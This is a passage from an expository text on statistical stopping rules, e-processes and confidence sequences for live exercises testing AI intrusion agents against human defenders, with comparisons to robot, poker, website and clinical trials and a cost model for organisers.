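The proof covers only true rates of exactly 20% and 50%. When an attacker wins about a third of its matches, its wins raise the total about as much as its losses lower it, so the total can stay between the boundaries for a long time. At a true rate of 35%, 29% of exercises are still undecided after 17 matches, and about one in twelve is still undecided after 30. The average exercise takes 14.4 matches, only slightly fewer than the 14.7 for the fixed test with curtailment.

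In *A Modification of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1960), Anderson describes these as cases where nobody cares much which decision the test reaches. That assumption suits a factory inspecting batches better than an intrusion exercise, because an AI that beats staffed defences 35% of the time is well above the threshold. Anderson's remedy replaces the two constant boundaries with sloping ones and sets a maximum length for the test.

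An exercise with 17 defending teams has to set a maximum number of matches anyway, which statisticians call truncation. The evaluators must decide in advance what to conclude if neither boundary has been reached by then. Power falls to 71% if they make no claim. The other option is to make the claim at 7 wins, as in the fixed test, which gives 79% power and a 4.1% false-alarm rate. If the exercise stops as soon as the verdict is settled, the second option takes 8.0 matches on average at 20% and 10.0 at 50%, while the fixed test with curtailment takes more than 13 at either rate.

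The rule-in cut-offs are nearly the same as in the design with cut-offs for every match, which required 6 wins within 12 matches instead of 11. Most of the extra saving at 20% comes from the strict futility stops. An attacker that wins half its matches loses its first four 6% of the time, and Wald's test then ends the exercise. Armitage's *Sequential Analysis* reports that designs built with a maximum sample size from the start can be nearly as efficient as Wald's test at the two chosen rates, and more efficient between them.

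### Betting against the threshold rate

Wald's test still requires the evaluators to follow a stopping rule. They can avoid this by dropping the lower boundary and raising the upper one from 16 to 20. The likelihood ratio then serves as an e-process, a running measure of evidence. Under the null hypothesis that the attacker's true rate is 20% or less, its expected value is at most one no matter when the evaluators stop.

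Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain e-processes through betting. Imagine a gambler who doubts the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with $1 and stakes everything on each match, at odds that would be fair if the attacker won 20% of the time. One such bet multiplies the money by 2.5 after a win and by 0.625 after a loss. If the true rate is 20%, the expected multiplier is

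0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1

If the true rate is 10%, each bet multiplies the gambler's money by 0.81 on average, so the gambler expects to lose money. The bet is favourable only when the rate is above 20%, so large winnings are evidence of a rate that high.

| Attacker's record | Gambler's money |
|---|---|
| 1 win in 1 | $2.50 |
| 3 wins in 3 | $15.60 |
| 4 wins in 5 | $24.40 |
| 5 wins in 6 | $61.00 |
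| 1 win in 8 | $0.09 |
| 7 wins in 17 | $5.60 |

A lucky gambler can grow rich in a fair game too, but Ville's inequality (1939) says the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α times the starting stake is at most α. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example of a gambler making fair bets, who has at most an even chance of ever doubling the stake. For a 5% limit, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20 times the stake. To see why, suppose the gambler starts with $1 and plans to quit on reaching $20. The expected money at quitting is still at most $1, so the chance of holding $20 is at most 1 in 20.

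Because of the word "ever", the evaluators can look after every match and stop because the result is convincing, the budget has run out or the director needs an answer. They can also continue past the planned end. After the attacker wins 7 of 17 matches, the evidence is only 5.6. If the organisers then find three more defending teams and the attacker wins two of those matches, the evidence rises to 21.7, which is enough to support the claim.

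The gambler may also change the bet between matches, as long as the new bet is fixed before the next match begins. A badly chosen bet makes the stake grow slowly. If the attacker's true rate is 35%, a bet on 50% grows the stake by about 1.5% per match, so the stake would take about 200 matches to reach 20. With a bet on 35%, it would take about 50. An evaluator who doesn't know the rate can estimate it from the earlier matches and bet on the estimate, or split the stake among several rates.

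### What the freedom costs

If an evaluator applies the threshold of 20 but stops at 17 matches regardless of the result, the false-alarm rate is 2.7% and the power is 74%, compared with 3.8% and 83% for the fixed test. Power is lower because the threshold also guards against false alarms in later matches, which will never be played. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) reports that e-processes often lose substantial power when the sample has a fixed maximum.

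de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, give an exact account of the unused error. For a bet that is exactly fair under the null hypothesis, it has two parts:

unused error = α × (expected overshoot + expected money of gamblers who have not reached the threshold)

Overshoot is the gambler's money above $20 when the gambler crosses that line, averaged over all exercises, with exercises where the gambler never crosses counted as zero. In the running example, 2.3 of the 5 percentage points go unused, 1.0 because of overshoot and 1.3 because of unfinished gambles.

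Evaluators who commit to a maximum of 17 matches can recover some of the lost power by lowering the threshold. A threshold of 10 raises power to 78% and keeps the false-alarm rate at 4.5%. Evaluators can still stop earlier for any reason, but they can't add an eighteenth match. Under this rule, three straight wins are also enough to support the claim, which a developer would surely dispute.

| Rule, at most 17 matches | Wins needed for the claim | False-alarm rate | Power |
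|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | 7 within 17 | 3.8% | 83% |
| Wald's test, truncated | 4 within 5, 5 within 8, 6 within 11, 7 within 17 | 4.1% | 79% |
| E-process, threshold 20 | 4 within 5, 5 within 8, 6 within 11, 7 within 14, 8 within 17 | 2.7% | 74% |
| E-process, threshold 10 | 3 within 3, 4 within 6, 5 within 9, 6 within 12, 7 within 15, 8 within 17 | 4.5% | 78% |

Fischer and Ramdas reduce the overshoot itself, without requiring a maximum. After three straight wins the gambler has $15.60, and a fourth would bring $39, almost twice the $20 the claim requires. Their method caps the payout at $20 and uses the difference to soften a loss, so that a losing gambler keeps $14.50 instead of $9.80. In their simulations with normally distributed data, this saved between 3.4% and 11.8% of the observations.

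*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) argues that evaluators can look after every match without giving anything up. It starts from any fixed test and tracks the probability, under the null hypothesis, that the test will end in a rejection given the results so far. For the 17-match test, that is the conditional power at 20%. Evaluators who play all 17 matches get the same verdict as the fixed test gives, so they lose no power. If they stop early, the method makes the claim at random with the current probability, which is 68% after 5 wins in 6 matches. Evaluators who don't want to leave the verdict to chance have to wait until the probability is 100%, which is the same as curtailment.

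For an exercise with a known number of teams, a design with planned cut-offs is therefore usually better. Lindon, a statistician at Netflix, argues for continuous monitoring in a very different setting, where Netflix tries new software on a small share of devices as measurements arrive. The company wants to withdraw faulty software at once and has far more data than any exercise produces. In an exercise, the e-process is most useful when nobody knows how many teams will turn up, or when someone may later demand more matches.

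### The rule-out claim

To support a rule-out claim, the gambler instead bets against the hypothesis that the true rate is 20% or more. The extra matches needed for flexibility are easier to see here, because a fixed test needs only 14 straight losses.

Suppose the gambler bets that the attacker's true win rate is 5%. Each attacker loss multiplies the gambler's money by 0.95/0.8 = 1.1875, and each attacker win multiplies it by 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. Reaching $20 takes 18 straight losses. The running example has at most 17 matches, and an attacker that loses all of them leaves the gambler with only about $18.60.

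A bolder gambler bets on a rate of 0%. Each loss multiplies the money by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so 14 straight losses are enough to reach $20, the same number as in the fixed test. But a single win multiplies the money by zero, and no number of later losses can recover it. A gambler who bets on 5% can still reach $20 after one win, but then needs 26 losses in all.

Splitting the stake equally between the two bets is a sensible compromise. After n straight losses the gambler has

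½ × 1.1875^n + ½ × 1.25^n

which passes $20 at n = 15. One extra match keeps half the original stake in a bet that a win can't wipe out. In a 17-match exercise this is mostly a theoretical comfort, since recovery from a win would take 30 losses. It matters more if the developer may pay for a second exercise next month and wants to carry the evidence forward.

All three bets must be chosen before the first match. If an evaluator bets on 0% only after seeing 14 losses, those losses can't count as evidence for that bet.

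### Confidence sequences

Evaluators often want a range for the success rate as well as a yes-or-no answer. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, like an ordinary test, is reliable only if they look at the results once, at a planned point. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value with the stated probability, however often evaluators look.

The construction runs a separate gamble against every possible success rate, each starting with $1. A rate stays in the interval as long as the gambler betting against it has less than $20. The gambler betting against the true rate reaches $20 in at most 5% of exercises, so the interval contains the true rate at every look in at least 95% of them.

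One all-purpose bet spreads the stake evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%, like the uniform prior in the last section. The rule for keeping a rate p in the interval after S wins in n matches then becomes

(n + 1) × P(exactly S wins in n matches at rate p) > 0.05

After 5 wins in 6 matches, this gives an interval from 28% to nearly 100%, which excludes the threshold rate. After 7 wins in 17, it gives 13% to 75%, wider than the ordinary exact interval of 18% to 67% because it allows looking at any time. The extra width is greatest for an attacker that never wins, because the gambler has spread money over many rates that the record contradicts. After 17 straight losses, the upper limit is still 29%, and excluding 20% takes 29 straight losses.

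Once an interval in the sequence has excluded a success rate, that rate can stay excluded. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the guarantee allows evaluators to keep only the values common to all the intervals so far. Suppose the 5 wins in 6 matches come first and the attacker then wins only 2 of the next 11. The lower limit remains at 28%, even though the interval for the full record starts at 13%. Keeping the higher limit is valid if the success rate has been constant throughout, which a reader may well doubt after such a sharp decline.

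### An audit that chooses its own cases

The bets above concern one success rate. But evaluators looking for weaknesses usually move on to whatever seems promising, so a success rate over all matches has no clear meaning. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) study what such a search can establish in ordinary AI tests, where people often check only 10 to 50 cases and choose them as they go.

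They define a failure mode as a group of inputs, making up at least a set share of use, on which the system's average score is below a set level. They then test two opposed null hypotheses:

- The model's null says that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found evidence of one.
- The auditor's null says that within a budget of m observations, the auditor will have homed in on failing groups and will stay on them. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

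At most one of these two hypotheses can be true, because an auditor cannot home in on a failure that doesn't exist. Zhou and colleagues can therefore run an e-process against each, stop when either e-process reaches 20, and keep the overall chance of a false conclusion at 5% without further correction.

For the model's null, they compare four ways of betting. The simplest bets on a fixed accuracy somewhat below the required level. The second bets on an accuracy estimated from earlier results. The other two hedge these bets by dividing the stake among many possible starting points. The hedge helps because an auditor may need a while to find the weak spot, and a gambler who has staked everything from the first case may have little money left by then.

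The auditor's null is harder to test. Zhou and colleagues prove that before observation m, no valid test can have more power than its false-positive rate. The data can't rule out that an auditor who has found nothing so far will succeed with the next case. Betting on a pass therefore starts only at observation m.

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated a model's right and wrong answers. The required accuracy was 85%. In three of the four versions, the model was weak at chemistry, with accuracy as low as 25–40% in the worst. In the fourth, it had no failure mode. An automated auditor retrained a small neural network after every answer and chose the next question from those the model seemed most likely to get wrong. Each test could use up to 250 questions, with m set to 40, and each setting was repeated 100 times.

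The bet that combined estimation with the hedge found failures most often. Adaptive auditors did much better than auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan, and no method reported a failure mode in the version that had none. An auditor that was given the failing group in advance reached a conclusion fastest, after 15 to 25 observations, so the paper's headline claim that about 20 observations can be enough describes the best case. An auditor that has to search for that group needs more, and one that tries to show that a sound model passes must first use up its budget.

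The second experiment audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With the required level set at 83%, the same betting method was again the best of the adaptive methods. The auditor had access to only the text of the notes and the category definitions, yet it learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

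The value of a pass as evidence depends on the auditor's skill. In the first experiment, the auditors with fixed plans often passed models that had a real failure mode. These passes were statistically correct, because those auditors had failed to find it, but a reader could easily take them as proof that the model was sound. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass implies soundness only in the limit of a large budget, and only for an auditor certain to find a failure eventually if one exists. They cite earlier criticism that poorly designed attack tests can amount to "security theater".

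The same applies to an exercise in which the evaluators search for a scenario where the attacker wins more than 20% of its matches. If they try only well-defended networks, or the agent's operators know one way in, the defenders will pass and nobody will have learned much. The numbers are also discouraging. Even the boldest bet needs 14 straight losses for a rule-out claim, which leaves three of the 17 matches for the search. Finding a weakness is much more realistic. (The next section covers steering, including e-values for ranking several systems.)

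### What these methods do not protect against

Ville's inequality holds whatever the reason for stopping, but only if the bets are fair or worse under the null hypothesis. In the running example, this means that the attacker's chance of winning each match, given everything that happened before it, is at most 20%. Live exercises can break this condition in several ways.

Dependence between matches is the easiest problem to overlook. Suppose the attacker always beats one defending team in five and never beats the others, so its success rate over all teams is exactly 20%. If each team plays four matches in a row, there is a 20% chance that the first team is a weak one, in which case the attacker wins all four matches and the evidence reaches 39. The false-alarm rate is therefore already 20%, four times the limit, before the second team plays.

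The remedy is to bet once per team. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), which concerns surveys where each person answers several questions, counts respondents instead of answers. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) similarly bets on whole episodes when the observations within an episode are related. In the exercise, if the attacker wins a share x of its matches against a team, the evaluators can multiply the evidence by

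0.625 + 1.875x

The expected multiplier is 1 when the average share is 20%, and four wins against one weak team now multiply the evidence by 2.5 instead of 39. But sixteen matches, four against each of four teams, count as only four bets. Repeated matches against the same team give a steadier estimate for that team but provide little information about other teams.

A success rate that drifts during the exercise causes a different problem. Suppose the attacker has a 50% chance of winning each of its first five matches, while the defenders are still learning their tools, and a 5% chance in each of the other twelve. Its average over the exercise is 18%, below the 20% threshold. Yet it has a 19% chance of winning at least four of the first five, which would end the exercise with a rule-in claim even though the rate was above the threshold only in the early matches. An e-process can show that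 the rate was above 20% at some point, but not that it still is. If a confidence sequence shrinks until it contains no rates, drift is one likely explanation.

The definition of a win must be fixed before the first match, even though the gambler may choose a new bet before each one. Suppose the attacking AI lost its first match and won the next three, bringing the evidence to 9.8. In the fifth match it copies the marked file, but the copy is damaged. If the referee scores this as a win, the evidence rises to 24.4 and the evaluators announce that the AI is above the threshold. If the referee scores it as a loss, the evidence falls to 6.1. The best protection against letting that one call decide the exercise is a referee who doesn't know the tally and applies a definition written in advance.

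## How much does stopping early save?

No published live AI intrusion exercise seems to have used a formal stopping rule, so nobody has measured how much one would save in such an exercise. The 2026 exercises described earlier all ran on fixed dates.

Researchers have tested early-stopping rules on robots, poker programs, websites and drugs, where trials also take money or people's time. The savings they report range from about 1% to 97%, partly because they compare their rules with different baselines. The 97% comes from Pilditch's tests of optstop on automated evaluations with thousands of cheap trials, so it is less useful here than evidence from trials that take more money or people's time.

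### Robot trials

Robot tests, like live exercises, require somebody to reset the scene after every trial. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that researchers typically manage 10 to 60 trials per setting. The trials are usually meant to show whether a new policy (the program that controls the robot) succeeds more often than the old one.

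With STEP, the evaluator looks at the results after each pair of trials. The method is similar to the exact designs from earlier sections. The evaluator chooses an error limit and a maximum number of trials, and STEP spreads the limit evenly over them. With a 5% limit and at most 50 trials per policy, each look may add 0.1 percentage points of false-alarm risk. A linear program then finds the records at which the evaluator can stop without exceeding that allowance. The added difficulty is that "no better" covers many cases, such as both policies succeeding 10% of the time or both succeeding 80% of the time, so STEP checks the error rate across a grid of equal success rates.

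Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to completed sets of trials and recorded where it would have stopped:

| Task | Success rates | Trials available per policy | STEP's stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel (real robot) | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Clean up a spill (real robot) | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Put a carrot on a plate, with more or fewer distracting objects (real robot) | 59% and 68% | 100 | no decision |
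| Put a carrot on a plate, two policies (real robot) | 68% and 76% | 100 | no decision |
| Put a spoon on a towel (simulation) | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket (simulation) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stack cubes (simulation) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The saving depends mostly on how much the two policies differ. STEP would have cut the trials in the spill comparison by 84%, but it would have saved none in either carrot comparison. Snyder and colleagues estimate that differences as small as those in the carrot comparisons need a trial limit of about 500. Across all four comparisons on real robots, STEP would have used 227 of 300 trials per policy, a saving of 24%.

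The paper's headline figure, "up to 32%", is STEP's saving in trials over an older sequential method. On the three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy and the older method needed 578. Compared with running the full 1,500 trials, STEP saved 74%. Its whole advantage over the older method came from stacking cubes, where both policies almost always failed. The older method relies on a normal approximation, which works badly at such low success rates. On the other two tasks, the older method needed 36 and 125 trials, and STEP needed 36 and 131.

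When the difference was large, the sequential methods stopped after similar numbers of trials. An e-process that needs no maximum number of trials stopped after 20 trials on the towel task and 7 on the spill task, compared with 19 and 8 for STEP. An evaluator who expects a large difference can therefore choose whichever rule is easiest to explain.

The running example is a simpler problem than these robot trials because it compares one attacker with a fixed threshold of 20%. Comparing two attackers means estimating two unknown success rates. By the usual approximation, a fixed-size test with a 5% false-alarm limit and 80% power needs about 28 matches per attacker to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 50% one, so 17 matches would not be enough for even one attacker.

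### Partial credit

A robot that finishes 90% of a task and one that never moves both score zero if only complete success counts. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a second method, N-SCORE, that can use scores in between. It works like the betting in the last section. After each pair of trials, the evidence that the new policy is better changes to

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score))

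Scores run from 0 to 1. The size of the bet, ξ, is between 0 and 1. As before, the evaluator fixes each bet in advance and stops when the evidence reaches 20.

Partial credit helps because the formula uses the difference between the two robots' scores. If both robots fail and only success counts, that difference is zero, so the two trials add no evidence about which policy is better. If the robots instead score 0.7 and 0.2 for the parts they completed, the same trials change the evidence.

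Snyder and colleagues tested this on ten tasks from an earlier robotics study. Five used real robots, with 50 trials per policy, and five used simulation, with 200. The original researchers had defined six to eight levels of progress for each task in advance, so the same trials could be scored both ways:

| Trials used, both policies together | Real robots | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 500 | 2,000 |
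| STEP, success or failure only | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 286 | 598 |

The reported saving of up to 70% compared with the fixed plan comes from simulation. On real robots, N-SCORE saved 43%. Compared with STEP on success and failure alone, partial credit reduced the number of trials by 24% on real robots and 53% in simulation. An older betting method needed 260 trials on the real robots, slightly fewer than N-SCORE, so partial credit mattered more than the new formula.

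On two of the real-robot tasks, cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, no method could distinguish the policies in 50 trials each when trials were scored only as success or failure. With partial credit, N-SCORE distinguished them after 29 and 36 trials. But one real task and one simulated task remained undecided under both kinds of scoring.

An intrusion also has stages. In the exercise where the agent must copy a file from the finance server, the referee could give a quarter of a point for each of four steps. Suppose two agents get this far (the figures are hypothetical):

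| Furthest stage reached | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% |
| Finds the finance server | 30% | 20% |
| Takes over a second machine | 15% | 30% |
| Gets into the finance server | 10% | 25% |
| Copies the file | 5% | 15% |

Agent A wins 5% of its matches and agent B wins 15%. If they play under the same conditions, both lose about 81% of the time, and those pairs say nothing about which is better. The number of matches that a fixed comparison needs is roughly

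matches per agent = 6.2 × (variance of A's score + variance of B's score) / (difference in average score)²

The 6.2 comes from the same error limits as before, 5% and 20%. If only wins count, the difference between the agents is 0.10 and each needs about 108 matches. With stage scores, the agents average 0.275 and 0.54, and 16 matches each are enough.

That example favors partial credit because agent B is better at every stage. Partial credit can also greatly increase the number of matches needed. Suppose two other agents behave identically until they get into the finance server, which each does in 40% of matches. One then copies the file in 5% of all matches and the other in 15%. Their average stage scores differ by only 0.025, and the early stages add a lot of variation. If each agent stops at each of the three earlier outcomes in 20% of matches, the comparison needs about 2,100 matches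 per agent with stage scores, but still only 108 with wins.

The choice of stages therefore matters a great deal. Over 200 episodes of simulated attacks against a team of five AI defenders, *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) measures how often the attacker compromises at least one machine, how many machines it discovers, and how many attack actions it attempts. The first two measures could serve as stages. The number of actions helps spot an agent that does nothing, but it would be a poor score in a live exercise because an agent could raise it with noisy, useless attempts. Even the number of discovered machines might penalise a careful agent that goes straight to its target.

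Evaluators should choose stages that every successful attack must pass through and fix their weights before the first match. If they compare scoring systems afterwards and keep the one that separates the agents, the error limit no longer holds. The rule-in claim still depends only on wins.

### Poker against professionals

The best-known contests between AI and paid human experts are in poker. In 2017 the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals, who played in parallel from morning to evening for 20 days, with a $200,000 prize pool (Kim and Sandholm, 2026, *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*). The organisers had fixed the number of hands in advance, and the match ran to the end.

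*AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports that Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand, at 99.98% significance, or about 3.5 standard errors from zero. (The big blind is a forced opening bet that poker players use as a unit.) If the true margin was close to the observed one, a fixed match of about 60,000 hands would have had an 80% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test. So the match was probably about twice as long as an ordinary test required, though the result of a public contest also has to be convincing to people who don't trust statistics.

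Most of those hands were needed because luck in the cards hides differences in skill. AIVAT, a method from 2018, removes some of that luck. A computer estimates how good a player's position is after each card and compares this with the average over all the cards that might have come. If a lucky card raised the player's prospects by three big blinds, the method subtracts three from the result:

corrected result = actual result − Σ (estimated value after the chance event − average estimated value before it)

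The corrections average zero even if the estimates are poor, as long as the probabilities are right and the evaluator sets the estimates before each hand. Better estimates remove more noise. AIVAT can also correct for an agent's own random choices if the evaluator knows their probabilities. Pluribus, a later poker program, lost money overall in one experiment against five humans at a time, but the corrected results showed that it was the stronger player.

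Li, Chen and Huang combined this correction with confidence sequences, the intervals from the last section that evaluators can check at any time. They used 71,439 hands that 15 AI configurations had played against fixed opponents, with no human professionals involved. They replayed the hands in many random orders and measured how soon the interval for average winnings narrowed to plus or minus one big blind.

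The correction reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. With an asymptotic confidence sequence, whose guarantee holds only in the limit of a large sample, uncorrected results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as corrected ones. With a method designed to be exact at any sample size, that median ratio was only 1.37.

The reason for the gap is the largest possible result of a single hand. Each player starts a hand with 200 big blinds, so one hand can move up to 200 in either direction. An exact method has to allow for a rare, enormous loss that hasn't happened yet, and no quiet run of hands can exclude it. In the version that Li, Chen and Huang used, the gambler may never bet more than half of the allowed maximum. This puts a floor under the width of the interval:

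half-width ≥ 4B × ln(2/α) / t

Here B is the largest possible result, α is the error limit and t is the number of hands. With B = 200 and α = 5%, the exact method needs at least 2,950 hands to reach a target of one big blind. The formula doesn't include the variance, so removing luck cannot lower this minimum. The asymptotic method estimates the variation from the hands played so far and assumes that estimate is reliable. For a target of half a big blind, it needed a median of 57 corrected hands, while the exact method needs at least about 5,900, more than any run in the data contains.

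The asymptotic method's speed has a price. In a separate simulation with no true effect, Li and colleagues monitored 2,000 runs of up to 5,000 hands each:

| Method | Runs that wrongly found an effect |
|---|---|
| Ordinary 95% interval, stopping at the first favourable result | 61% |
| Asymptotic confidence sequence | 10.4% |
| Exact-style confidence sequence | 0% |

The ordinary interval's errors usually came early, with a median stop after 59 hands. The asymptotic method prevented most of these errors but still made twice as many as its 5% limit allows. The exact-style method made none, but it is not strictly exact in this test because Li and colleagues took its bound from the data. They also have no proven limit on the size of a corrected result for full no-limit poker.

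They do prove a bound for Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of the game. A raw hand there can win or lose at most 13 chips, but the bound on the corrected result is 117 because the corrections can add up. Li and colleagues give a rule of thumb in which the required number of hands grows with either the bound or the ratio of the variance to the target half-width, whichever is larger. For a target half-width of half a chip, that rule implies that the exact method would need about four times as many hands with the luck corrections as without them.

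Scoring each match as a win or a loss, 1 or 0, avoids this problem. For an attacker that wins 20% of its matches, the standard deviation of the score is 0.4, so the worst case is not far from the typical one. Exact rules therefore work reasonably well with 17 matches. If the referee scored each match by the estimated damage to a company, a single catastrophic break-in might count as much as hundreds of ordinary ones. The evaluators would then need to cap the score in advance or accept a very long exercise. An asymptotic method would not solve the problem with so few matches.

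A live exercise could correct for some luck too, but only for random events whose probabilities the evaluators know. If they draw lots to decide which of three networks each team defends, they could adjust for an agent that faced the easy one. They don't know the probability that a defender will notice an alert, so they couldn't correct for that.

They would also have to choose the adjustment before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm tuned the value estimates after seeing the results of the Pluribus hands, and could make the same players appear to have either won or lost, with overwhelming statistical significance each way. When they instead gave less weight to uncertain estimates, they needed up to 43% fewer hands to reach a conclusion, but risked some bias.

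### Websites and drug trials

Companies that test changes to websites and apps have the most data on stopping rules in routine use. Perini and colleagues describe a design for Meta that checks the results daily from the fifth day. A change is launched early if it is very likely to pass the final test, and dropped if it is very unlikely to. They applied the design to about 2,000 experiments, some of which compared two identical versions, so that any success was a false alarm. The average length fell from 14 days to 7.97, a reduction of 43.1%.

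This gain comes partly from letting some experiments run for up to 17 days instead of 14. In simulation, keeping the maximum at 14 days raises the chosen design's average length from 8.16 to 9.17 days and reduces the saving from 41.7% to 34.5%. For a 17-match exercise, a proportional extension would mean keeping about 21 defending teams available. The design also allows a 10% false-positive rate, twice the usual limit in this running example, which makes early stopping easier.

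Perini and colleagues calculate that the shorter experiments would let Meta run 76% more of them. That assumes another experiment is ready to take each free slot. They also observe that staff often hesitate to stop once the stopping rule is met, because they want more data or are waiting for other measurements to settle. Each day of delay reduces the saving.

In medicine, a commonly quoted figure is that 68% of published group-sequential trials stopped early. The source is Stevely, Dimairo and colleagues (2015), in *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, a review of how well such trials report their methods. They found 68 trials, of which 46 had stopped early:

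| Reason for stopping | Trials |
|---|---|
| Futility, alone or with safety or outside information | 28 |
| The treatment worked | 10 |
| Poor recruitment or lack of money | 6 |
| Safety alone | 2 |

The share of all planned group-sequential trials that stop early is probably lower. Stevely and colleagues searched for phrases such as "early stopping" and "interim analysis", which are less likely to appear in reports of trials that ran to their planned end. They avoided an index term for trials that had ended early, because it would have biased the sample, but searching free text only reduces that bias. Most of the trials appeared in prominent journals, and about three-quarters were about cancer. Six of the 46 stopped because of problems with recruitment or funding, not under a statistical rule.

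The 68% also doesn't show how much each trial saved, because a trial that stops at 90% of its planned size counts the same as one that stops at 30%. The redesign of the HYPRESS trial by He and colleagues, who cite the figure, is a better guide. With four interim looks that could stop the trial only for success, the average number of patients fell by 30–34% when the drug worked, but by only about 1% when it did nothing. Most of the early stops in the review were for futility, so a rule that doesn't allow stopping for futility would miss many of the available savings.

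### What a live exercise would pay

All these figures count trials, hands, days or patients. An organiser also needs to know how much of the budget remains once the rule says stop. A simple model has three parts:

total cost = set-up + (cost per booked day × days booked) + (cost per match × matches played)

Set-up covers building the network and writing the scenario. A booked day pays for one defending team, a referee and a room. The cost per match covers only what the organisers spend if the match goes ahead, mainly computing and restoring the network afterwards. Suppose the figures are as follows, all of them hypothetical:

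- set-up costs $150,000
- a booked day costs $12,000
- a match costs $500
- each match takes one day, so 17 matches take 17 days

The full exercise costs $362,500. If it stops after match 13, it has used 76% of its matches, and the most that four cancelled matches could save is 24% of the budget. The actual saving depends on the bookings:

| Arrangement | Days cancelled in time | Saving | Share of budget |
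|---|---|---|---|
| Teams accept cancellation at any time without charge | 4 | $50,000 | 14% |
| Organisers book whole working weeks, starting on a Monday | 2 | $26,000 | 7% |
| All 17 days are booked and non-refundable | 0 | $2,000 | 0.6% |
| All 17 teams play at the same time | 0 | nothing | 0% |

In the weekly arrangement, match 13 falls on the Wednesday of the third week, so the organisers have already paid for Thursday and Friday. They can cancel only the two days in the fourth week. A two-day notice period has the same effect.

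Stopping early saves a larger share of the total cost when the set-up is cheap. If the organisers already own a suitable network and spend only $20,000 preparing it, the full exercise costs $232,500, and the same $50,000 saving is 22% of that. An organisation that tests every new model on the same network would have this lower set-up cost from the second exercise on.

Existing competitions are closer to the bottom of the table. On 13 April 2026, the organisers of the American student final asked qweary to keep four days free from the 23rd (qweary, 2026, *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals*). Sending one team home on the second day would have saved very little, since everybody had already set the time aside.

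Stopping at match 13 is close to the average for the fixed test with curtailment, which takes 13.6 matches at a true rate of 20% and 13.25 at 50%. Under the most flexible arrangement, curtailment saves an average of 12–13% of the $362,500 budget. The truncated version of Wald's test that makes the claim at 7 wins averages 8.0 and 10.0 matches at those rates, which would save 31% and 24%, but it has slightly less power. With non-refundable bookings, even the larger saving comes to about $4,500, a poor return for the lost power.

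The most an organiser should pay for the right to cancel also depends on these averages. If an exercise lasts 13.6 matches on average, cancellable days are worth up to 25% more than firm ones, because 17 / 13.6 = 1.25. If the average is 10 matches, they are worth up to 70% more. Booking teams firmly up to a planned look and paying the rest a standby fee may be cheaper than either option.

Organisers could also try to shorten individual matches. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes ending an agent's run once its outcome is predictable, using records of other agents on the same task. This saves computing in an automated test. In a live match, it would mostly save the defenders an afternoon of work, and the prediction would be weaker because those records don't show how this team of defenders will respond.

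When the bookings are firm and a second model is waiting, the four remaining teams can play against it, so the $48,000 already spent on their days goes towards another exercise. Otherwise, the organisers may as well hold the last four matches for $500 each. Under curtailment these matches cannot change the verdict, but they add four teams' results to the record.

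## Which match should be played next?

Organisers who have paid for four more teams and have several attackers waiting must decide who plays whom. They could follow a timetable, draw lots, or steer, which means using the results so far to choose the next attacker, defender team or scenario. Many chess tournaments steer by pairing players with similar scores, so that fewer games are one-sided.

Using earlier results to choose the next match can make each match more informative, but the attacker's win rate alone then no longer measures its strength. An attacker that meets only teams of its own level will win about half its matches, however strong it is.

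### How much one match can teach

Most steering rules start from a model of strength. If the attacker has strength a and the defending team has strength d, the logistic model gives

P(attacker wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

A match is even when the two sides are equally strong, and each extra point of strength multiplies the attacker's odds of winning by about 2.7. If the attacker's chance of winning is p, one match gives p(1 − p) units of information about the difference in strength. That is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 for a match at 90–10 odds. One even match therefore gives about as much information as 2.8 lopsided ones, because evaluators learn little when a strong favourite wins.

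The standard error of the estimated difference is one over the square root of the total information. It is 0.49 points of strength after 17 even matches and 0.81 after 17 matches with 90–10 odds.

These figures describe how precisely strength is known. The effect is reversed for a success rate against one kind of team, because the standard error of the rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 17 matches, the standard error is 12 percentage points at a true rate of 50% and 7 at 90%. An evaluator who wants a precise success rate therefore has no reason to look for even matches.

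### Choosing between three teams

Information per match ignores what the match costs. A fuller rule picks the match with the highest

expected information gain / cost

The expected information gain is the evaluators' uncertainty now minus their average uncertainty after the match. Statisticians often measure it in bits. A question with two equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty, and a settled question has none.

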